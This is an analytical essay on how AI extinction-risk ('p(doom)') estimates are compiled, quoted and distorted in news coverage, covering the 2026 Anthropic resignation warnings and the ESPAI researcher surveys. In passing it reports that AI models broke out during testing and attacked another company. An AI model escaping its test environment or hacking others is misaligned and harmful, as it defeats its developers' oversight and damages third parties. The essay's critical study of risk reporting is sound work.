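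PauseAI's list of p(doom) estimates is also a campaign document. It ranks the estimates from highest to lowest alongside the risks of other ways to die. Ten rounds of Russian roulette, which are fatal about 84% of the time if the player spins the cylinder before each pull, appear between the estimates from Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. The list ends with the yearly risk of a shark attack, followed by an appeal to join. In 2024 PauseAI put the lowest estimates first and noted that the figure from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, referred specifically to an AI takeover. By 2026 it had reversed the order and removed the note.

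Compilers also use one another's work. Yampolskiy's post with the eight nines linked to PauseAI's list, and Wikipedia's editors then cited the post. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* refers readers to both. All five estimates in Shendruk's table match those in *P(doom)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article from March 2026. So a figure that appears in four places may still come from one editor's reading of one remark.

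The entry for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shows how much can depend on that editor. In June 2025 the Wikipedia table listed his estimate as over 50%, citing a CNN story from June 2016 about Musk's plan for a household robot. The story quoted Altman as telling a tech forum the previous autumn, "I think AI will ...most likely lead to the end of the world." Somebody had converted "most likely" into a percentage, using a shortened quotation that was almost ten years old. By March 2026 an editor had replaced the figure with "over 0%", citing a video interview from October 2025, and Shendruk printed that figure in September.

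The two tables use different sources for Altman, so they can't show whether he has changed his mind since 2015. Anyone who compared them without knowing this would think he had gone from expecting the end of the world to barely worrying about it. "Over 0%" also rules out almost nothing, since it is true even of someone who is 99% sure of doom.

Other entries have similar problems:

- Both copies of the article put Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, at 50%. According to the footnote, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a decade, and thought it more than 50% likely that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity. Multiplying the two gives a little over 25%. An editor had apparently taken one step of the chain for the whole. Bengio's own total was about 20%, and the table now has that figure.
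- The June 2025 copy has Hinton at over 50%. The later one cites the same 2024 question session but adds that this was his independent impression, and that he said 10–20% once he had taken everything into account. These are the two kinds of estimate that King distinguishes.
- Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, appears at 10–90%. The range was his interviewer's. In the transcript quoted in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky's book, Leike answers that he would probably give the same one.
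- In March 2026 the table included the blogger Roko Mijic at between −60% and −50%. A probability can't be negative.

Some lists are more informative. AI Impacts records the outcome and deadline with each number, so it has two entries for the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% for humanity losing its future if people create something more intelligent than themselves this century. The Wikipedia table has only the 10% estimate. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, and marks those who build or fund the systems they are assessing. A reporter could print either list in little more space than an ordinary table.

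### Who is missing

Even an accurate table would include only people who had given a number or whose words somebody had converted into one. Huang rejects Hinton's figure and offers none of his own, so he isn't in Wikipedia's table. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, isn't in it either. Crouse quotes him as saying that runaway AI could be "a real problem" and that humans should stay in charge, but that view doesn't include a percentage. Thousands of researchers are missing because no reporter or podcaster has ever asked them for an estimate.

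The people included are an odd sample. Of the 31 in the March 2026 table, twelve have estimates of 50% or more, counting Bengio's mistaken one, whereas the same article gives 5% as the median in a survey of AI researchers. The table includes a technology journalist, a podcaster and a former regulator. It also changes without explanation. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, was listed at 0% in June 2025 but was missing nine months later.

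News editors then choose again from the people who have spoken. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine experts, all of whom warn that AI could kill everyone. The headline made the selection plain, and listing worried experts is not dishonest. But the list would look the same whether nearly everyone in the field was worried or hardly anyone was. Pairing Yampolskiy with LeCun doesn't solve the problem, because it shows only how much two people can disagree.

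A quotation can establish that a particular person was willing to say something in public. When the head of a leading AI company gives a one-in-four chance of things going very badly, that is news whether or not he is right, but the quotation is weaker evidence of what he privately thinks. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and admit to more fear elsewhere, while Crouse mentions the opposite suspicion, that talk of doom is a form of marketing. Finding out how opinion is spread among experts requires choosing people before knowing their answers, asking them all the same question, and counting those who don't reply.

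## The September 2026 coverage of the Anthropic extinction warnings

Hubinger's estimate, a single unexplained number, became international news within a day in September 2026. Reporters all started from the same few public posts, so readers can compare what each one kept, dropped and added.

### The posts

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of training an AI model, almost all of that time at OpenAI. According to TechSpot, he moved to Anthropic only in July 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

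Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", a remark that the British radio station Gaydio included in its news report.

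Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both men and a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks. Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", that this could happen in the next few years, and that senior staff were generally the most worried.

Only Hubinger gave a probability, and he gave it as his own. He used "we" only for the belief that AI could kill everyone. Coxon's time frame ran to the end of the decade, Hubinger's ran to September 2036, and Marks's covered the next few years.

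### How the warning spread

The Wall Street Journal interviewed Coxon on the day he resigned. PBS News Hour (2026), the American public broadcaster's main news programme, opened with the story on Wednesday evening, in a segment titled *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks*. Its presenter said the post had over 70 million views. By Thursday afternoon the count had passed 150 million, according to Forlini's (2026) Fortune commentary, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

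These numbers count views, and one person can account for several. In *'Gambling with our lives'*, the Associated Press (AP) story as Fortune ran it, Huamani (2026) conflated views with people, writing that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight".

On Wednesday Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently. He added, "If that happens then most people could die." Axios printed both conditions. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted only "Most people could die", which made his conditional argument read as an unconditional prediction.

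Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for an international treaty. Country singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini, who covers AI full time, wrote that an AI warning had come up for the first time in her group chat with reporters who cover other subjects, and that an arts reporter there asked what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse".

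Other insiders had issued similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared their view counts with Coxon's, which passed 100 million within days. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His warning drew about a million views in two days.

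Lichtenberg offers several explanations. Hubinger and other current employees publicly backed Coxon, and one of them, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". The public had also turned against the industry for other reasons. Polls showed that a majority came to oppose data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by September 64% of respondents in one survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who resent AI companies over electricity bills may be more willing to believe the worst about them, although opposing a data centre doesn't imply any view on extinction.

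His other explanation is the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and by repeating it they make it more plausible to others. This can happen with true claims as easily as with false ones, so Lichtenberg concludes that Coxon's reach doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton. That conclusion is sound, but it undercuts his opening remark that "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly", because crowds judge well when people make up their minds independently, and in a cascade people copy one another.

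Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon, told PBS viewers that the warning drew attention because Coxon was quitting the industry, his claims were so severe, and AI systems had recently hacked other companies. Leike and Sharma had also quit, so resignation alone can't explain why Coxon's warning drew more attention than theirs. The hacks are a more plausible explanation. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models had broken out during testing and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon disclosed similar incidents. But the hacks, the polls, Hubinger's number and Coxon's media tour all came at about the same time, and nobody can separate their effects from a single case.

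### Headlines

Hubinger's sentence contains a speaker, a lower limit of 10%, an outcome and a deadline. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept all four in its full headline. A subheading described the odds as "Just slightly less than the Jets' 2026 playoff odds". The comparison helps American football fans grasp the size of the number, but bookmakers can estimate the Jets' chances from past seasons, and Hubinger had no comparable record to use.

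Other editors changed at least one part:

- CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has no deadline in the headline.
- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, an article for the San Francisco news site SFist, turned "more than 10%" into 10%. Her opening sentence added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger's post did not contain.
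- PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put a paraphrase in quotation marks, as if Hubinger had written it.
- Fox Business gave McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, an accurate headline with the deadline included. But the page title, which browsers display on the tab, was "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". People admit facts, so the verb made a personal guess sound like something the company had known and concealed.

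The PBS website and Fortune ran the same AP story under different headlines. PBS used *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), while Fortune wrote that Coxon had quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". Huamani had correctly written that the three years covered both companies. Anyone who read only Fortune's headline would have thought Coxon had years of inside knowledge of Anthropic, when he had worked there for about two months.

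### How the deadline moved

The deadlines "by the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" sound alike but are about six years apart, and writers confused them in both directions. The opening sentence of Axios' first report said all three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was true only of Coxon and perhaps Marks. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, a report for the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, quoted Coxon correctly in the article, but the headline gave him Hubinger's longer deadline, inside quotation marks. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, also gave Coxon Hubinger's deadline. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, an explainer published by the broadcaster Scripps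 on 17 September, described AI exterminating humanity "within the decade", which could mean either deadline.

The slip that changed the estimate most was Shendruk's, in moving Hubinger's ten-year deadline to 2030, a year that would end in about 4.3 years. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years implies only about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.9^0.43), so Shendruk's version more than doubled the risk. Also assuming a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about a 22% chance over ten years. Hubinger gave no year-by-year figures, so it is unknown how much of his 10% falls by the end of 2030.

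Forlini's headline, which also gives the date 2030, is a fair reading of Coxon. But Coxon said that people in the industry believed AI *could* kill everyone by then, and he gave no probability. Readers who combined his date with Hubinger's number would have got an estimate that neither man had given.

### Ten reports compared

Headlines leave little room for qualifications, so a fair comparison has to include the articles beneath them. The table covers a hand-picked sample of ten news reports and explainers from that week, including *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* in Fortune (Nolan, 2026) and one from The Washington Times (2026). Nine are from American outlets and one is from a British outlet, and The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and the BBC are missing. The counts describe only these ten articles and can't show how common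 any fault was in the coverage as a whole, let alone in a less dramatic week.

| Report | Deadline for the 10% | Whose estimate | Expert who thinks the risk is low | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, first report | Next decade | Hubinger's, in his words | None | Calls the warnings impossible to validate |
| Axios, "breaks containment" | Next decade | Hubinger's ("in his view") | None | "Shorthand for enormous uncertainty" |
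| Scribner, for Axios | Omits Hubinger's figure | – | LeCun | Gut feeling |
| Nolan | Next decade | Hubinger's, in his words | None | Not explained |
| Huamani, for AP | Omits Hubinger's figure | – | None | – |
| Semafor | None | Hinton's, echoing Hubinger | None | Not explained |
| PBS News Hour | Within a decade | "We think" | None | Not explained |
| The Washington Times | Next decade | Hubinger's | None | Not explained |
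| Williamson | Within ten years | Hubinger's | None | Not explained |
| Maxwell | Next decade | Hubinger's, in his words | None | Not explained |

The deadline appeared more often in the articles than in the headlines. Of the eight reports that gave a 10% figure, only Semafor's omitted the deadline. Six of the eight also presented the estimate as Hubinger's own, though only three kept the words "I personally think".

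Television coverage misattributed the extinction estimate. Ramkumar told PBS viewers that one of Anthropic's top scientists had said, "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" of extinction within a decade. Hubinger had used "we" in the previous sentence, about what AI could do, so the misquotation presented a personal estimate as the position of a group, perhaps of the company. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, then attributed a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, who had given no number.

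The Washington Times reported Hubinger's number but garbled his claim. It wrote that he "predicted such changes are greater than 10% plausible", leaving readers to work out that "changes" meant the death of everyone. The article also reported Coxon as saying that the technology was gambling with people's lives, when he had accused the companies, a difference that matters in deciding who is responsible.

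AP was more cautious and left out the 10% estimate, so readers of its story didn't learn that a senior Anthropic employee had put a number on the probability of extinction. Huamani wrote that "some working on AI development" believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, which is milder than Coxon's "people building AI" and "kill us all". It is also easier to defend, since Coxon couldn't speak for everyone who builds AI.

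Nobody in the ten reports explained how Hubinger had reached his figure. Nolan came closest to giving it context by setting it beside a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about loss of control. But she gave no time frame for those answers, so readers couldn't tell whether they were comparable with an estimate for the next ten years.

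Axios handled the question in two ways within a week. Scribner wrote that there was "no scientific way to determine the odds". The "breaks containment" article talked of calculation but later explained that AI researchers may use a figure such as 10% as "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". It then gave the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

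The two statements are compatible, because people can use a number to express uncertainty they can't calculate. But Axios named no researcher who uses 10% this way, and Hubinger doesn't describe his estimate as shorthand in his post. Someone who is very uncertain could just as easily say 2% or 40%. The Boeing comparison shows why the public was alarmed, but an aircraft engineer who gave odds of one in ten would normally have test results to support them.

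Of the ten articles, only Scribner's quoted an expert who considers catastrophe very unlikely, but it was one of the two that left out Hubinger's estimate. So no article combined his estimate with a quote from a scientist who disputes the danger and a plain explanation of where such estimates come from.

In the terms of Nisbet and Scheufele's typology, these reporters invoked a consensus instead of undermining one with the usual pattern of "experts disagree". Semafor described pioneers who "reaffirm" the warning, and The Washington Times described insiders who "agree" with it. When reporters did report a dispute, it was usually about sincerity. Four of the ten reports mentioned the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger to promote themselves or shape regulation, and one quoted a sceptic about the danger itself.

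### Arguments about the coverage

The harshest criticism came from the technology journalist Karl Bode, who accused the press in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) of telling the public that software "had gained human-level awareness" and was about to kill everybody. None of the ten reports made that claim. Bennett told viewers that nobody was describing a chatbot out to kill people, Scribner wrote that today's systems aren't plotting to end the world, and Maxwell noted that Hubinger thought the present risk was low. Bode may have had other outlets in mind. He mocks The New York Times for presenting Coxon's resignation as a brave "rebellion".

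Bode has a stronger case when he objects that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence". No report in the sample contains evidence for a 10% chance of extinction, though six describe AI systems breaking out of tests or hacking other companies, which bears on whether developers can control their models. Bode lists the idea that software has "slipped its leash" among Coxon's false beliefs, but OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves announced that this had happened during testing. Many steps separate a breakout during a test from human extinction, and few of the reporters spelled them out.

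Bode and other critics also think that the press did the industry's marketing. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argued in the Irish Times that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the sector attract investment. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Ramkumar replied that Coxon had left the company and had nothing obvious to gain, and Forlini added that Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares. That answers the charge for Coxon but not for Hubinger, who stayed, although motives don't settle whether the warning is true. A post announcing that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would also be an unusual way to attract investors, and Axios noted that many people saw it as a "nightmare communications gaffe".

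In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Axios's editors took nearly the opposite view, writing that because insiders see models that the public hasn't seen, "it seems reckless not to take them seriously".

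An employee who has tested an unreleased model knows things about it that an outside critic can't, and an employee's account of what colleagues fear is evidence of those fears. Neither kind of knowledge makes someone an authority on the probability of extinction. Most of the ten reports gave Hubinger's job title beside his estimate without distinguishing knowledge of the company and its models from expertise on extinction risk. Gold had complained that journalists treat a number from someone with such a title as an expert finding.

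Ball's headline and Shendruk's article also both criticize talk of extinction for distracting people from harm AI is already doing. Shendruk points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a fraud in which scammers used faked videos of Canada's prime minister to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Apart from the hacks, the ten reports include little about such harm, although Axios mentioned public anger over jobs, power bills and data centres. But a survey of AI fraud would be out of place in a report on a resignation. To show that extinction stories push out other coverage, a critic would have to count stories over a longer period.

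Other critics wanted Coxon himself to be more specific. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof of specific negligence, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he wasn't blowing the whistle on anything, because he had revealed no private information. Forlini, who quoted both, agreed that he should have supplied documents, named projects or proposed a law. In December, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) made a similar complaint in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, writing that people who issue such warnings never seem able to name a project to shut down or a person to sanction.

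Coxon said more about remedies than Forlini suggests. The Washington Times reported his view that the summer's hacks had made slowdown agreements between American labs more viable, and Ramkumar told PBS viewers that Coxon wanted a coordinated global slowdown. Coxon was vague about wrongdoing, however, and the reporters in the sample uncovered none themselves. Ramkumar had interviewed him, and AP asked him and both companies for comment but got no reply in time. Otherwise the articles consist largely of the posts, other people's reactions to them and earlier news.

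The case for publishing the warnings anyway is that people in government should know what the builders of a technology fear. Axios' editors made this case openly, telling readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" but that members of Congress in particular needed to be aware of them. Forlini also defended Coxon against critics who thought he had done more harm than good, and suggested that a post without much detail might make it easier for other employees to speak up. These are good reasons to report that Hubinger said 10%, and to print "impossible to validate" beside the number, as Axios did and most other outlets didn't.

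Some readers treated Hubinger's post as a threat from a company, as the computer scientist Cal Newport did in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. That reading puts the post in the public accountability frame, where the accuracy of the 10% estimate matters much less.

In the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) judged that coverage of the debate had left the public "uncomfortably short on answers". The ten reports support his judgment, though reporters could not have supplied every answer, because nobody knows the true probability. They could have asked Hubinger how he chose 10%, what would make him lower it, and how many of his colleagues would give a similar figure. Coxon's claim about "the people building AI" depended on the answer to the last question. Three current employees had supported him by name, and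 more than 1,300 people at AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow development. But signing such a letter doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is.

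## Surveys of AI researchers and the percentages taken from them

Surveys can test Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe, because they can reach researchers who have never signed a letter or spoken to a reporter. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 5% and 10% that Nolan cited alongside Hubinger's estimate came from the 2022 survey.

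### Who answered and what they were asked

AI Impacts chooses people to survey by where they have published. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team contacted about 4,271 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and that 738 (17%) replied. In 2023 the team added four more conferences and journals, offered each person $50 and reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the results of both surveys and was published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

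Each person got a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short. Nearly everyone who finished got a general question about the long run. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Some people in 2022, and nearly everyone in 2023, also got one of the narrower questions in the table. These were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers can include futures in which people survive without power.

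| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: extremely bad long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Any cause: AI advances lead to extinction or similar | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control: human inability to control AI leads to it | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years: AI advances lead to it by then | – | – | 655 | 5% | 41% |

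The loss-of-control question had the highest median, even though every extinction that results from a failure to control AI also counts under the any-cause question and so can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be due to chance, or to people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

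AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* adds that opinion happens to divide close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. The 2023 answers fit that explanation. On the any-cause question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and on the loss-of-control question, 51% did. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A reporter who saw only the medians might think researchers consider one danger twice as likely as the other.

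The medians also don't show how widely the answers varied. On the general question in 2022, a quarter of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes no chance, while 48% put the chance at 10% or more. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), 9% put it at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016. The mean in 2022 was 14%, almost three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. By October 2023 the mean had fallen to 9%, although ChatGPT had come out since the 2022 survey and prominent scientists had begun to warn the public. The median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

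Many of the respondents could be described as both optimists and pessimists, though journalists who report a dispute among experts often sort them into one group or the other. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These respondents made up about a third of the sample (0.68 × 0.48 = 33%). Since 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, more than half of those who did so were optimists overall. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

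Other answers from the 2023 survey could have supported very different headlines. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Yet 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority.

Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* after the journal had published the 2023 survey results, and she described the 2024 results as still "coming soon". Reporters still quote older answers. Nolan's article used answers that were four years old, and it gave no deadline for extinction because the 2022 questions had none. The surveys' only extinction question with a deadline covers a hundred years. If the risk were constant, a 5% chance over a century would be about 0.5% per decade, a twentieth of the 10% that Hubinger gave for the next ten years.

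### "Half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023, a claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction spread through talks, podcasts and newspapers. Sundin's (2023) fact-check for the site Warp News, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced the claim to the loss-of-control question in the 2022 survey. Of the 162 people who answered that question, 81 gave a probability of 10% or more.

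The claim changed as people repeated it:

- Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made it the main argument of a popular talk. His website said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would "go extinct from their inability to control AI". He had dropped the possibility that people survive but lose power.
- The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for Time, wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI "at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". He had also dropped the failure of control, so his sentence described the any-cause question, which had a median of 5%. Later in the essay he repeated the claim about "half of all AI researchers".
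- The historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing with others in the New York Times, attributed the answers to "over 700 top academics". That was roughly the number of people who had taken any part of the survey.

Tegmark asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path, but AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate the risk from AI.

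Sundin's correction was also misleading. He divided 162 answers by 4,271 invitations and reported a response rate of 4%, but the software had shown the question to only a random part of the sample, and people who weren't shown it shouldn't count as non-respondents. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so between 42% and 58% of all those taking the survey would probably have put the risk at 10% or more. The share was similar in larger samples, at 48% of 559 people on the general question that year and 51% of 661 on the loss-of-control question in 2023.

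Harris and Tegmark had the "half" and the "10%" about right. But they exaggerated the outcome by narrowing it to extinction, and they wrote as if the whole field had replied.

Sundin argued more convincingly that people who repeated the claim ignored the good news in the same survey. On the general question, 20% of respondents gave extremely good outcomes at least a 50% chance, about twice as many as gave extremely bad outcomes that high a chance. He suggested a parody headline, "AI researchers: 50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" He got that figure by adding the average probabilities of "extremely good" and merely "on balance good" outcomes.

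### Headlines about 5%

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the 2023 results as a preprint in January 2024, and many news outlets used the median in their headlines. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* began by reporting "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% median came from other questions, while the question about loss of control had a median of 10%. The article also understated the optimists' worries by saying that roughly half of them gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when that half had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

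*Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024), published on the science news site IFLScience, had the subheading "Overall, they put the odds at around five percent." That sounds as if the researchers had agreed on an estimate, but 5% was the median of widely varying answers.

Other readers mistake 5% for the share of researchers who are worried, which makes the worry look like a fringe concern. Grace had warned against this mistake ten months earlier. 58% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even the share who gave them at least a 50% chance was above 5%, at 9% in 2022.

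Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticized the survey, reported the result most clearly: "Half of respondents predicted a probability of 5 percent or more." This sentence is as short as the faulty ones but is hard to mistake for a count of worried people or a joint estimate.

### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 survey invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that some questions required people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not all researchers accept.

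That assumption makes the answers to the general question conditional estimates, and a reporter should say so. But the assumption can't explain the 5% median, because the any-cause question had the same median without it. The complaint that the survey planted the idea of extinction is harder to dismiss. According to AI Impacts, only half of the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. The narrower extinction questions came near the end, after the general question had given extinction as an example.

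Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that its questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, how capable the AI would be or when this would happen. This leaves the answers as ambiguous as personal p(doom) estimates. Grace, who ran the survey, accepts part of this criticism. She writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and there is some evidence that it was only a small part. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. Headlines that mention only extinction therefore go further than Grace does.

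Some critics mention the research's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, consider AI an existential threat. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. She has also published arguments against the idea that AI will cause extinction. Her reply makes it less likely that anyone distorted the results, but funders can still influence which surveys are done. A group with other interests might have spent the same money asking about AI and employment.

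The low response rate matters more. If the 85% who didn't reply in 2023 would all have said zero, then only about 9% of the researchers invited would have given extremely bad outcomes at least 5% (0.58 × 0.15). Nobody believes that, but the response rate alone can't rule it out. Grace has to rely on indirect evidence, and she has a good deal of it:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know that the survey would ask about extinction.
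- About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Even if the least worried people were the ones who left or skipped the question, the medians would still be 5%.
- Only about 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median for the narrower questions was also 5%.
- People who took their first degrees in Asia were less likely to reply and gave higher median estimates, so their absence lowered the results slightly. Women were also less likely to reply, and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

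These checks make it very unlikely that worried researchers produced the median by volunteering in large numbers. They are less effective at ruling out that some researchers refuse because they think such surveys are silly or harmful. Grace's small informal poll suggested that about 10% of those who didn't reply might have had reasons connected with their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. In 2024, two of the twelve people who explained their refusal said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected from such research, but twelve people are too few to show how common that motive is. The evidence from completion rates is also weaker for the 2022 survey, the source of the "half of AI researchers" claim, because only 73% of respondents finished it.

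Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that busy senior people were missing for the same reason. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers among those who replied. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and Grace's replies don't answer that objection. ESPAI covers authors at particular technical conferences and journals, a narrower group than the term "AI researchers" in news reports suggests.

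### Percentages and "1 in X"

The answer format can affect survey results far more than the choice of respondents. In a survey connected with its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public, all college graduates, for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000).

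The percentage answer, 5%, is 750,000 times higher than the other, 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues report an almost millionfold gap for questions about existential risk from AI. A gap that large exceeds any plausible difference of opinion between groups of experts.

The form of the answer and the examples had both changed, so the comparison can't show which change mattered or which answer was better. People who have to answer in percentages may think of whole numbers, and 1% is already high for a rare event. After reading about the odds of a lightning strike, they may take 1 in 300,000 as a starting point, although those odds have nothing to do with AI.

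Grace doubts that the researchers in her survey meant tiny probabilities when they wrote 5%. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would more likely have entered 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny probability. She adds that people who had thought most about the subject gave similar or higher numbers, though more thought should have lowered the numbers if they were a mistake. These are good arguments, but people who take a danger seriously are also more likely to spend time thinking about it. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to researchers, even if their training makes them less prone to it.

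ESPAI's results include an inconsistency. Respondents expected machines to be able to do all human occupations about 70 years later than all human tasks, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

### Other experts, other questions

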